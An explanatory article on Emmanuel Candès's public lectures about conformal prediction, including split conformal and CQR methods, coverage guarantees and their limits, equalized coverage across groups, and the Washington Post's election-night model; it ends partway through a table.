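# Emmanuel Candès's public lectures and remarks on statistics and reliable AI

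## Why Candès wants statistical guarantees for black-box models

Emmanuel Candès is a mathematician and statistician at Stanford University. In lectures and interviews since about 2019, he has argued that people should not rely on a machine-learning model for consequential decisions until they have measured and bounded its errors. He holds the Barnum-Simons Chair in Mathematics and Statistics and is an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Emmanuel Candès*. The National Academies' *Emmanuel Candès* (2026) records that he was born in Paris in 1970, studied at the École Polytechnique and took a doctorate at Stanford under the statistician David Donoho. He then held a chair at Caltech before returning to Stanford, where he later headed the statistics department, according to the same profile. He is known largely for compressed sensing,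 a theory for reconstructing an image or signal from far fewer measurements than engineers once thought necessary. In 2026 he and Camillo De Lellis shared the Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences, a Hong Kong award. His half recognised work on "applied problems in information theory, signal processing and statistics", according to the citation in the Hong Kong Laureate Forum's *The Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences 2026* (2026).

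In his talks on reliable prediction, Candès often kept a title but changed the contents. *Mathematics in the Real World* (2019), a lecture in Tokyo, began with medical imaging and ended with the problems of black-box prediction. Those problems became the whole subject of *Reliable predictions?* (2020), an online lecture on 12 May. In a later version, at the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar*, he added counterfactual questions, such as how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment. In 2021 he appeared on a Stanford podcast with Russ Altman, which Stanford Engineering's *Emmanuel Candès* summarises. In 2022 he lectured on conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's output into a range or list of outcomes with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. These lectures included *Conformal Prediction in 2022* (2022), given in Padova in September,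 and an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose abstract is NeurIPS's *Conformal Prediction in 2022*. A few months before the American election of November 2024, he recorded a long interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz, Quanta Magazine's *How Is AI Changing the Science of Prediction?*, which remains the fullest statement of his views for a general audience. In autumn 2025 he gave *What Statistics and AI Offer Each Other?* in California and again at Princeton.

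His 2026 keynote for the International Chinese Statistical Association differs from the rest because it is about building a generative model, with speed and image quality as the aims. Its abstract, in ICSA's *Keynote Speaker*, describes W-Flow, a way of training a network to generate an image in one step, about 100 times faster than multi-step diffusion models of similar fidelity. The abstract includes no error guarantee.

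### Two applicants with the same forecast

Between 2020 and 2024, Candès repeatedly used the example of a college that receives more applications than its staff can read, so it hands part of the screening to an algorithm. The algorithm takes in features, which are things the college knows about an applicant, such as school grades, test scores and perhaps the essay converted into numbers. It predicts a label, which is something the college does not yet know, such as the applicant's grade point average (GPA) after two years of study. Candès calls an algorithm a "black box" if it is too complex to analyse mathematically and can be judged only by its inputs and outputs. A point prediction is a single guess with no statement of its likely error.

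In the Quanta interview he supposed that the algorithm predicts a GPA of 3.4 for two applicants, but that the evidence supports a range of 2.9 to 3.9 for one and 3.3 to 3.5 for the other. An admissions officer who sees only the point predictions will treat the applicants alike, though the first range is five times as wide and only the first applicant has much chance of ending up below 3.0. Candès drew the same contrast in finance, between a promised return of 6% give or take 1% and a return of 6% give or take 10%, where the investor may lose money.

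Each range is a prediction interval: a span of outcomes built to contain the true one with a stated probability. That probability is the coverage. Candès writes the requirement as

P{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)} ≥ 1 − α,

where Xₙ₊₁ stands for the features of a new applicant, Yₙ₊₁ for the GPA that this applicant will in fact earn, and C for the rule that converts features into an interval. The error level α is the share of misses one is willing to allow, so 90% coverage means α = 0.1. The n in the subscript counts the past cases. In Padova Candès wanted the requirement to hold for any sample size and for any probability distribution, including one that nobody knows.

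To find out how wide the intervals must be, the college holds out a calibration set of past students whose college grades it already has and whose records were not used in training. It runs the algorithm on these students and compares each prediction with the grade the student earned. It can also check which kinds of student produce larger errors, so two applicants with the same forecast can get intervals of different widths. The training data would not serve this purpose because, as Candès warned in the Padova slides, a model's errors are much smaller on cases it has already fitted than on new ones, and neural networks are an extreme case.

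The guarantee depends on whether the past students are a fair guide to the new applicant. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new cases doesn't change their joint probability. Drawing all the cases at random from one population is enough to satisfy it. Under exchangeability, the new applicant's error is equally likely to have any rank among all the errors, so a statement about past errors carries over to a future one without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The condition can be hard to meet in admissions, because a college sees grades only for the students it admitted who chose to enroll, while the algorithm has to judge everyone who applies.

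### The argument for calibrating outputs

Candès accepts prediction without a theory of the underlying mechanism. In Tokyo, he traced it back to Francis Galton, who predicted sons' heights from their parents' in 1886, and Ronald Fisher, who sorted iris flowers into species in 1936. Neither had anything like Maxwell's equations for heights or petals, but their models were simple enough to study with pencil and paper, so a statistician could often derive how large the prediction errors would be. That is no longer possible with random forests, gradient boosting and deep neural networks, sometimes used in combination. Theoreticians are trying to develop such analysis for these models, as Candès acknowledged to Strogatz, but a hospital or a college cannot wait for their results.

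Institutions already act on the predictions. Candès's examples in Padova were self-driving cars and the diagnosis of disease, and the podcast summary adds finance, justice and national elections. In the abstract of the 2020 lecture, Candès asked what guarantee there is that the college algorithm is accurate, and how anyone knows that it is not biased against certain groups of applicants. No one can answer either question from a predicted 3.4 alone. He regards leaving out the uncertainty as a failure of honesty as well as of technique, and in Padova he called the duty to convey it "Data ethics 101".

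Candès argues that statisticians can supply the missing information from outside the model. In 2020 he said he would wrap a statistical procedure around the black box rather than open it up and try to understand its underpinnings. He described this to Quanta Magazine as treating the output of black boxes "as statistical objects". Predictions are then data, so one can estimate the distribution of their errors and ask how surprising a given outcome would be. That is the idea behind a p-value, the standard measure of surprise in statistics. Candès's point was that the old concepts still apply to new models even when the old formulas do not.

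This argument combines a mathematical claim with a judgement about trust. The mathematical claim, which can be proved, is that held-out cases are enough to bound any model's error rate, provided that exchangeability holds. The judgement is that, to trust a model, a decision-maker most needs a bound on its error rate. Someone could accept the mathematics in full and still think that the model's internal workings should be examined.

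### The objection from interpretability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that a person can follow from start to finish, such as a short list of rules or a points score, rather than on a black box with an explanation attached afterwards. She denies that such models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, and she warns that after-the-fact explanations can misdescribe what the black box computed.

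Suppose a clerk types an applicant's school GPA as 2.1 when it was 3.9. If the college uses a points score, the applicant can ask to see it, find the mistake and have it corrected. If the college uses a calibrated black box, the interval comes out too low and nobody can tell why. The coverage guarantee still holds because clerks made similar mistakes in the calibration set. Those mistakes inflated the measured errors, so the intervals still contain the truth 90% of the time across all applicants. The college has the error rate it needed, but the applicant can't tell whether this particular prediction is wrong. Rudin's objection is strongest in cases like this, where a person has a claim to contest a particular decision.

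Candès could reply that interpretable models still need calibration, and parts of this reply are in his own talks. A points score that everyone can read still produces a point prediction, and reading it will not show whether the likely error is 0.1 or 0.5. He told Strogatz how the Washington Post's data team forecasts election-night results for counties that have not yet reported. From what he had seen, the team's models were fairly simple, and the team calibrated them anyway. The wrapping procedure works on any model, so a follower of Rudin can use it on a rule list.

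Measurement can settle part of the dispute between the two programmes. If a transparent model yields intervals as short as the black box's at the same coverage, the black box has no advantage to offset its opacity, and Candès's argument gives the college no reason to keep it. When the features are essays or protein sequences, there may be no transparent alternative, in which case the choice is between a calibrated black box and an uncalibrated one.

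Candès seems to rank interpretability lower than Rudin does. In Tokyo he noted a tension between interpretability and model complexity, and remarked that people become comfortable with complexity because of its "tantalizing potential". On the same slide, under the heading "Things we cannot surrender", he listed replicability (today's conclusions must hold up tomorrow) and reliability (valid predictions with honest uncertainty), but not interpretability. He also asked how to avoid overstating what one can infer from a black box. That caution applies to his own method too, since a coverage figure supports claims about how often errors occur but not about what causes them.

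### Inductive reasoning and the Malaysian butterflies

Candès sees the core of statistics as the confidence that one can learn about unseen cases from seen ones without knowing the mechanism behind them, and he worries that universities teach it badly. He told Strogatz that introductory statistics courses train students to pick the right formula. He learned mathematical reasoning at school, then physical reasoning, and encountered inductive reasoning, the ability to generalise from particular observations, only as a doctoral student at Stanford. He would teach it early and without much mathematics, by getting children to see what makes it possible to go from a sample to a population and then to individuals nobody has yet observed. He thinks a curriculum that leans too far towards either mathematics or computer science could lose this kind of reasoning.

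His example is a problem from the first half of the twentieth century. In Candès's telling, the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet spent a year recording butterflies in Malaysia and noted how many species he had seen once, twice and three times. Back in England, he asked Fisher how many new species he would see if he returned for six months. Corbet's notes covered only species he had already seen, so, as Candès put it, "The answer is not in the question."

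Yet a short argument gets an answer out. Assume that each species turns up at random at its own steady rate λ per trip, which nobody knows. A species escapes the first trip with probability e^(−λ), and it appears on a second trip, lasting a fraction t of the first, with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Multiply the two and expand in powers of t:

e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) = t · e^(−λ)λ − t² · e^(−λ)λ²/2 + t³ · e^(−λ)λ³/6 − …

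The factor that multiplies t is the probability of seeing the species exactly once on the first trip, the factor that multiplies t² is the probability of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Summing these probabilities over all species and replacing the sums with the notebook's counts removes the unknown rates. The expected number of new species is then about f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of species seen once, twice and three times. This is called the Good–Toulmin estimator. With invented counts of 100, 60 and 40, and a return trip half as long as the first, the first three terms give 50 − 15 + 5, or roughly 40 new species, and the later terms are small. Candès pointed out that a laboratory counting types of cancer cell faces the same problem.

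In 2024 he said of such questions, "I don't think deep learning can be very helpful." A network fitted to Corbet's notebook has no examples of unseen species to learn from, and more computing power does not create any. But deep learning also produces the systems that now work alongside research mathematicians. Xinhua's *Shing-Tung Yau* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge proposed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, and that it set off a debate over the future of mathematical discovery. Systems of this kind can probably manage the half-page derivation above, which has been in print for decades. His remark therefore looks mistaken as a forecast of what AI could contribute to statistical reasoning. His point about method still holds, because the answer depends on an assumption about how the sample arose,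 whether a person or a machine does the reasoning.

### Where statistics stands beside data science

Candès told Strogatz that data science is much bigger than traditional statistics, which he called one of its "intellectual pillars". His example was his Stanford colleague Jure Leskovec, who assembled a dataset during the Covid-19 pandemic that tracked the daily movements of 100 million Americans. With it, Leskovec could fit an epidemic model to people's mobility in each place, whereas a single national model would have hidden the very different behaviour of California and Florida. Candès could not name a colleague in the statistics department who did anything like it.

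At a town hall at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference of statisticians, Candès's former doctoral supervisor Donoho observed that many departments had renamed themselves "statistics and data science", as if the two could simply be joined. He predicted that this would not work. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records his remarks. He compared Fisher to an ageing Mick Jagger in an Olympic crowd, ignored by younger people looking at their phones. He worried more that mathematics, and statistics with it, belongs to the age of print, which he thinks has already ended for most people. If he is right, no curriculum will remove this obstacle to Candès's plan to teach inductive reasoning early.

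Donoho also endorsed, nearly without reservation, a critique by the computer scientist Eric Xing that bears directly on Candès's programme. Xing had told the meeting that statisticians fixate on abstractions, and had listed "uncertainty quantification" and "bounds" among terms that can create an illusion of understanding. In his view, language models succeed while ignoring most of what statisticians consider good practice. He asked why safely pouring a glass of water 100 times should not be evidence enough, without the equations of fluid dynamics.

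Candès and Xing disagree less about that example than their rhetoric suggests. Candès does not ask for the fluid dynamics either, and he starts by treating the model as a black box. He would add a calculation of what the 100 pours support. If the pours are independent and conditions stay the same, 100 pours without a spill justify saying, with 95% confidence, that the spill rate is below about 3%. That may be ample for water but far too weak for a drug or an aircraft. Xing's complaint applies to theorems whose assumptions nobody can meet in practice, so a defender of conformal prediction has to show that exchangeability can be met. Later in the same meeting, Xing named uncertainty quantification for a given language model as a worthwhile problem for theorists.

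Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania gives statistics a larger role than either, for two reasons set out in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (Su, 2025). First, language models are already statistical models, because their abilities depend heavily on their training data and they generate text by random draws. Second, they are likely to stay black boxes. Su argues that their scale, and the variety of architectures and training algorithms that perform well, make it improbable that anyone will derive their behaviour from a few laws, as physicists do. Su therefore expects research on them to look more like biology, where investigators test relationships between observable quantities long before they understand the mechanism. The paper cites Candès's work with Chiara Sabatti on this point and lists conformal prediction among the useful tools.

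Su's second reason is a forecast, and progress in interpreting the internals of neural networks could weaken it. Candès's case is less vulnerable to such progress, because an engineer who understood every component of a model would still want to know how often it errs on new cases, and would have to count its errors to find out.

### His remarks on safety and policy

By 2025 Candès was describing the aim of this work as more powerful and "safer" AI. *Next Week's S.S. Wilks Memorial Seminar in Statistics* (Lawrence, 2025), the announcement of his Princeton lecture, includes the questions of whether a drug that an AI system ranks first will succeed in a clinical trial and how a firm can know that AI has automated a task correctly. Safety in these examples concerns wrong outputs in individual decisions, and a sample of checked cases can answer such questions. In November 2026 he went further,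 as reported in Hong Kong in *史丹福教授：AI安全是數學挑戰* (陳, 2026), saying that making AI systems safe is a mathematical challenge rather than a software problem and that the leading AI laboratories are recruiting mathematicians.

In his Tokyo lecture, Candès advised separating the statistical problem from the policy problem. The statistician would report how uncertain a prediction is for each group of people it affects, and the college, court or legislature would decide how much error to accept.

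## How he explains conformal prediction to wider audiences

Candès began his seminar lecture *Conformal Prediction in 2020* with films. Fifteen years earlier, people had used machine learning to predict how viewers would rate a film, where a wrong guess does very little harm. By 2020 they were using it in what he called sensitive applications. On a slide headed "Data ethics 101", he showed a predicted GPA as "3.62 ± ?" and asked why we don't see prediction intervals more often. For the Padova lecture two years later, he wrote out the kind of statement an admissions officer ought to get: given the candidate's high school, grades, test scores and other attributes, the model predicts a college GPA between 3.4 and 3.8.

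In both lectures, Candès then tries the obvious way to replace the question mark, which is to find the distance q that covers 90% of the model's errors on the training data and report every new prediction as plus or minus q. This fails because fitting the model makes those errors small. As Romano, Patterson and Candès observed in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), a deep network often predicts best when its training error is nearly zero, and then q is nearly zero too. If a network reproduced every training student's GPA to within 0.02, this method would also report its predictions for new applicants as accurate to within 0.02.

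Conformal prediction is older than Candès's work on it, and he credits its inventors. In Padova he named Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, whose book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* appeared in 2005. He cited a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman for the version he teaches first. He called Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, who wrote about the method for statistics journals, its "evangelists".

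### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction builds its intervals from the errors on a calibration set, in four steps:

1. Fit the model to the training cases. This gives a function μ̂ that turns features into a point prediction.
2. Score each of the n calibration cases. (Here n counts only these cases.) The simplest conformity score is the absolute error, |Y − μ̂(X)|.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean "round up". Call it q.
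4. For a new case, form the set of all outcomes whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the interval from μ̂(X) − q to μ̂(X) + q.

Suppose a college has 99 calibration students and sets α = 0.1. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, it takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 grade points, a forecast of 3.4 becomes an interval from 3.1 to 3.7.

Candès proves the guarantee in three lines, using nothing but ranks. Imagine that the college already knew the new applicant's eventual grade. It could then compute a hundredth error and rank it among the other 99. The model learned from none of these 100 people, so if the people are exchangeable, their errors are too. Leaving ties aside, the applicant's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it has rank 90 or lower with probability 90/100. That happens exactly when the error is no larger than the 90th smallest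 of the 99 calibration errors, which is to say when the interval contains the true grade. In general, with Sₙ₊₁ for the new case's score and k for ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

P{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)} = P{Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q} = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The college never has to compute the hundredth error. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new applicant's place in the ranking. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so the intervals are hardly wider than they need to be. The formula also shows when there are too few data. With eight calibration students, a 90% interval requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be the whole grade scale.

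The proof doesn't require a good model, but a poor fit leads to large, potentially infinite prediction sets, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If a college calibrated a model that forecasts 2.0 for every student, its intervals would cover 90% of students but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

### Intervals whose width varies with the case

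With absolute errors, every applicant gets the same margin. The two applicants from the Quanta interview would both get 3.1 to 3.7. Candès avoids this by changing the score. The proof used only the ranks of the scores, so the score can be any function s(x, y) that grows as the outcome y fits the features x less well, provided one chooses it before looking at the calibration cases. The prediction set becomes C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

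Choosing the score is also most of the practical work, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) explain that in the extreme case where the scores are random noise, the sets still have their coverage but are a random sample of the possible outcomes.

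The score that Candès features most in these lectures comes from his paper with Yaniv Romano and Evan Patterson. Their method, conformalized quantile regression (CQR), starts with a model that predicts two percentiles of the outcome instead of its average. To learn the 5th percentile of GPA, the model trains with a lopsided penalty called the "pinball loss". The penalty is 0.95 for each grade point by which a student falls below the estimate and 0.05 for each point above it. Training moves the estimate to the point where about 5% of similar students fall below it. A second estimate does the same for the 95th percentile. The range between the two is wider for students whose results are harder to predict.

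These learned percentiles carry no guarantee. In the 2020 lecture's demonstration, the raw ranges aimed at 90% coverage and contained only 72.31% of new outcomes. To correct them, one scores each calibration case by its signed distance from the nearer end of its range,

S = max{lower(X) − Y, Y − upper(X)},

which is positive if the outcome fell outside and negative if it fell inside. The value Q, chosen from these scores by the same ranking rule, then moves both ends of every new range: C(x) = [lower(x) − Q, upper(x) + Q]. Suppose the raw ranges for the two applicants are 2.95 to 3.85 and 3.35 to 3.45, and Q comes out at 0.05. The final intervals are 2.9 to 3.9 and 3.3 to 3.5, the ones Candès gave Strogatz. Had the raw ranges been too wide, Q would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk. After calibration, coverage in the demonstration was 90.01%.

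Calibration adds the same Q for everyone, so it corrects only the overall error rate. The differences in interval width come entirely from the quantile model, and if that model misjudges which students are hard to predict, adding Q will not correct the mistake.

In a second comparison, both methods used random forests and covered about 91% of new cases. The average interval length was 2.91 for split conformal prediction and 2.18 for CQR, about a quarter shorter. Romano and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, with 2,000 simulated training points whose spread varies widely and a few large outliers, but they report an average length of 1.99 for CQR. Simulated data like these suit an adaptive method, so their tests on 11 standard datasets are better evidence. CQR gave the shortest intervals on ten of them. The averages below are for a 90% target, with each outcome rescaled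 by its mean absolute value. The "locally scaled" method is an earlier adaptive version that divides each error by a prediction of its size.

| Method | Average length | Average coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal, random forest | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Locally scaled, random forest | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| CQR, random forest | 1.41 | 90.33% |
| Split conformal, neural network | 2.16 | 89.92% |
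| Locally scaled, neural network | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| CQR, neural network | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Uncalibrated percentiles, neural network | 1.49 | 88.51% |

The last row shows that, averaged over real datasets, the uncalibrated network missed its target by only 1.5 percentage points, so the lecture's 72.31% is a bad case rather than a typical one. Calibration is still worth having because nobody knows in advance whether their network will be a bad case. Romano and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which networks aiming for 95% achieved anywhere from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the settings.

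The same idea works for categories. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a naive 90% set is built by adding labels, from the most probable down, until their probabilities total at least 90%. Those probabilities may be wrong, so Candès asks what total would have captured the right label for 90% of the calibration cases. If the answer is 95%, he uses 95% for new cases, and a set of {a, b, c} might grow to {a, b, c, d}. An older method includes every label whose probability passes a fixed cutoff, so it may return an empty set when several labels are about equally likely.

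### Using all the data

When the data are split, the calibration cases don't help to train the model. Full conformal prediction, the older method, uses every case for both training and calibration. In Padova, Candès worked through it on a scatterplot. The method takes a candidate value y for the unknown outcome, adds the new case to the data as though y were true, and refits the model to all n + 1 cases. It keeps y unless the new case's error is unusually large among the n + 1 errors. When y is the true outcome, the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so the true value is kept with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the fitting method ignores the order of the cases.

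Each check gives a p-value, the share of the n + 1 errors that are at least as large as the new one. In Candès's example, the p-values fell from 0.2772 to 0.0099 as he tried successive values of y. A 90% interval would keep the y with a p-value of 0.1089 and drop the one with a p-value of 0.0990.

Refitting a large model for every candidate outcome usually takes too much computation. The 2020 lecture ends with a compromise called jackknife+, which Candès developed with Rina Barber, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani. It refits the model once for each past case, or batch of cases, leaving that case or batch out and recording the model's error on it. The ordinary jackknife applies all these errors to a single prediction from the full model, and in bad cases its coverage can be zero. Jackknife+ takes a separate prediction for the new case from each reduced model, adds and subtracts that model's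 own error, and uses percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval. With 100 simulated cases and 100 features, the jackknife covered 47.5% of outcomes and jackknife+ covered 91.3%. The proven minimum coverage for jackknife+ is lower, at 1 − 2α, or 80% when α = 0.1, though Candès noted that coverage is usually close to 1 − α.

### Election night at The Washington Post

The Washington Post was the first to apply CQR to a real-world problem, according to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021). Lenny Bronner, a data scientist at the Post, began building an election-night model for the 2019 Virginia elections. He refined it for the 2020 presidential election with John Cherian, a doctoral student in statistics at Stanford. Candès told Strogatz that the ballots are already in the boxes, but some boxes are still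 closed. The model learns from counties that have reported, then uses the demographics and previous vote of each remaining county to predict a range for its result. In the lecture, the outcome is the proportional change in a party's vote since 2016, so a county that went from 10,000 Republican votes to 11,000 has the value 0.1. The Post then combines the county predictions into state forecasts.

Jeremy Bowers, The Washington Post's director of engineering, said the tool was "not designed to call races or predict outcomes" (Axios, *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome*, 2020). Researchers had told Bronner's team that readers who see an average tend to ignore the uncertainty around it, so the Post left out the average and showed a bar shaded from more likely to less likely totals. On election night, Joe Biden's shading stretched much further up than down, because results from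 suburban counties that had finished counting suggested he could far exceed the Democratic vote of 2016. Candès had written of statisticians in the 2020 lecture, "Our job is to empower the user, not to play God". He later made the same point to Stanford News, saying he liked the model because it "avoids positioning the algorithm as the decision maker".

He plays down his own part. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he said that he had no first-hand experience of election forecasting and would be "a messenger" for the people who did the work. He said that some of the general principles were in his papers, but that the Post's team had done an enormous amount to make them work. Bronner and Cherian did have to add to the method, because CQR needs a representative sample and the first counties to report are often small places with more in-person voting. They assumed that if a county's vote had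 shifted in some way since 2016, similar counties would shift in the same way. They tested the model on every presidential election from 1992 on and found that its predictions closely matched the results.

Candès described this back-testing to Strogatz as running the model on a past election and checking that the intervals contain the real votes as often as they should. The team can also do this during the count. The documentation for *elex-live-model*, The Washington Post's open-source software, describes taking the places that have reported so far, finding their results in an earlier election, and computing the error they would have produced then. This shows how representative those places were in the earlier election, but not whether voters have since changed in a new way.

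Errors change from one election to the next, which was one reason for rebuilding the model. In *Election modeling in 2024*, a conference-style poster, Cherian, Bronner and Candès call the previous model unstable. The new one predicts state margins with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that stays stable when data are scarce, because early in the night there may be only about 250 counties to learn from. It blends this forecast with an extrapolation from counties that are partway through their count. Conformal prediction was by then one component of a larger statistical model. It is combined with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, to produce the intervals, on the assumption that the counties' errors are independent of one another.

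In Padova, Candès used the same election for a cleaner test. He randomly split 3,076 counties into 1,200 for training and 1,876 for testing. For each test county he ran the full conformal procedure with a 90% target, once with scores from quantile regression and once with the absolute errors of a linear regression. Over the three runs he showed, coverage ranged from 88.3% to 90.2%. With this many training and test counties, chance alone could easily produce such deviations from the target. The random split makes the counties exchangeable, so the result confirms that the theorem works when its condition holds. It is only weak evidence of how the method performs on election night, when counties do not report in random order. Candès addressed that problem next with a test in which the counties arrived from east to west.

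### What he leaves out for a general audience

Some of his simplifications are harmless. In Padova he called q the 90th percentile of the calibration errors and left out the "+ 1". With 1,000 calibration cases, this means using the 900th smallest error instead of the 901st, which lowers coverage from 90.0% to 89.9%. With ten cases coverage would drop to 82%, but ten cases are too few for most purposes.

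A bigger omission is that the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a college might have drawn, so the coverage it gets from the one set it uses can differ. Candès promised "exact prediction intervals" in the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, and on average they are very nearly exact. But Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 calibration cases, the coverage a user gets is typically between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, the standard deviation is about three percentage points for a college with 99 calibration students. An unlucky college might have 85% coverage for as long as it used the same 99 students. Listeners who hear "90%" would not guess this, though a larger calibration set largely removes the variation.

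His plain-language account also gives the college's reserved students two jobs, setting the overall error rate and showing whose intervals should be wider. But in CQR, the training students determine how widths vary, and the reserved students supply only Q. If the college freely used the reserved students for both jobs, it would again be judging a model on data it had already fitted, and would lose the guarantee.

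Of Candès's simplifications, the one about assumptions is the most likely to mislead. In his slides he claims that predictive inference is possible "under no assumptions!", though the Padova summary adds exchangeability in brackets. He told Strogatz that the method uses only "the fact that you draw students at random". That is true in a lecture demonstration, where the lecturer does the drawing, but it is an assumption in admissions and false on election night. Yet he told the podcast audience that, by the principles he had just explained, having seen "similar boxes" opened elsewhere would give "a very well-calibrated prediction" of a closed one. Those principles cover only boxes opened at random. For the boxes that happen to open first, the Post's forecasts depended on an extra assumption made by Bronner and Cherian and on their back-tests, and he mentioned only the back-tests.

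## What the coverage guarantee does not promise

Coverage of 90% is an average over everyone the model makes predictions for. Suppose 80% of a college's applicants come from large high schools and 20% from small ones, and the intervals contain the true grade for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which is all that conformal prediction guarantees, but an applicant from a small school is six times as likely to get a wrong interval as one from a large school. Statisticians call the overall average "marginal coverage", and they call coverage within a given group, or for cases with given features, "conditional coverage".

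*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), illustrates this gap with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, say by 10 to 15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25, provided that they make up at most 5% of patients and the statements to older patients are right often enough to compensate. The intervals for a larger group can't all be wrong, but with 90% coverage overall, a group making up 20% of cases could still get wrong intervals half the time.

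### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual

A patient would prefer a guarantee about people exactly like them:

P{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x} ≥ 1 − α

for almost every set of features x, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that when features vary continuously, a method can satisfy this only with intervals of infinite expected length. The difficulty is that no past patient has exactly the new patient's features. Without an assumption about how outcomes vary between patients, the data can't rule out something unusual at precisely x, and the only safe interval is one that excludes nothing. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes removes the obstacle, but coverage then depends on that assumption and reaches its target only as the sample grows without limit.

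Barber and colleagues examined a compromise that requires coverage for every subgroup making up at least a share δ of the population and ignores rarer ones. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction with the error level αδ instead of α. A subgroup's misses can't outnumber the total, so its miss rate is at most αδ/δ = α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, everyone gets a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one, which may be far too wide to use. The paper's main theorem is that no distribution-free method can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. The requirement is so demanding because it covers every subgroup that large, including bizarre ones that nobody would think to define.

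A college that wants more than coverage on average can list groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and get coverage within each. Otherwise it has to make extra assumptions and defend them. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), for example, cites a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the conformity scores follow a mixture distribution.

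### Equal coverage across groups

Candès used the predefined-groups option in a proposal about fairness. The full title of his May 2020 lecture includes "Equitable treatment?" after "Reliable predictions?", and in the abstract he wanted models to "apply to individuals in an equitable manner". *With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defined this as equalized coverage, which requires the intervals to contain the truth at least 90% of the time within each protected group, such as each race or sex. The procedure can train one model on everybody, then calibrates each group using only that group's calibration cases, so the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction applies within each group.

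They tried it on a 2016 American medical survey of 15,656 people, using 139 features to predict how much health care each person used, on a logarithmic scale. The table gives averages over 40 random splits of the data, with neural networks and a 90% coverage target. CQR is the adaptive method that calibrates predicted percentiles.

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
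| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal, pooled calibration | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Split conformal, calibrated by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| CQR, pooled calibration | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| CQR, calibrated by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Pooled CQR nearly equalized coverage without group calibration, so most of the improvement here came from letting interval widths vary. Group calibration guarantees that coverage will also be equal on other data.

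The white group's intervals are longer, and one could call that unfair too. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference in length is useful because it shows a decision-maker that the model predicts less well for one group, and may prompt them to collect more data or measure better features. Their method also requires each person's group as an input, which the law sometimes forbids a decision-maker to use.

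Two groups can have equal coverage overall but unequal coverage among people with the same outcome. For example, among students who earn top grades, those from one group might have grades above their prediction intervals more often than those from another. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equalizing coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, and finds that this is generally incompatible with equalized coverage.

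An experiment on how people use prediction sets poses a more serious challenge. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, naming a person's occupation from a written biography, and recognising the emotion in a recorded voice. Participants in each task were divided evenly among four conditions, and each answered 50 questions. One condition offered no help. In the other three, participants saw a set of likely answers and its expected coverage, about 90%. Each used a different method to produce the sets: pooled conformal calibration, conformal calibration by group, or average-k, a non-conformal method that applies one probability cutoff chosen to give a certain average set size. The groups were based on the age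 or gender of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not of the participants.

For each group, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. The last column below is the estimate for the most-helped group divided by the estimate for the least-helped group, so 1 means the sets helped every group equally.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap between groups (points) | Gap in average set size | Inequality of help |
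| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
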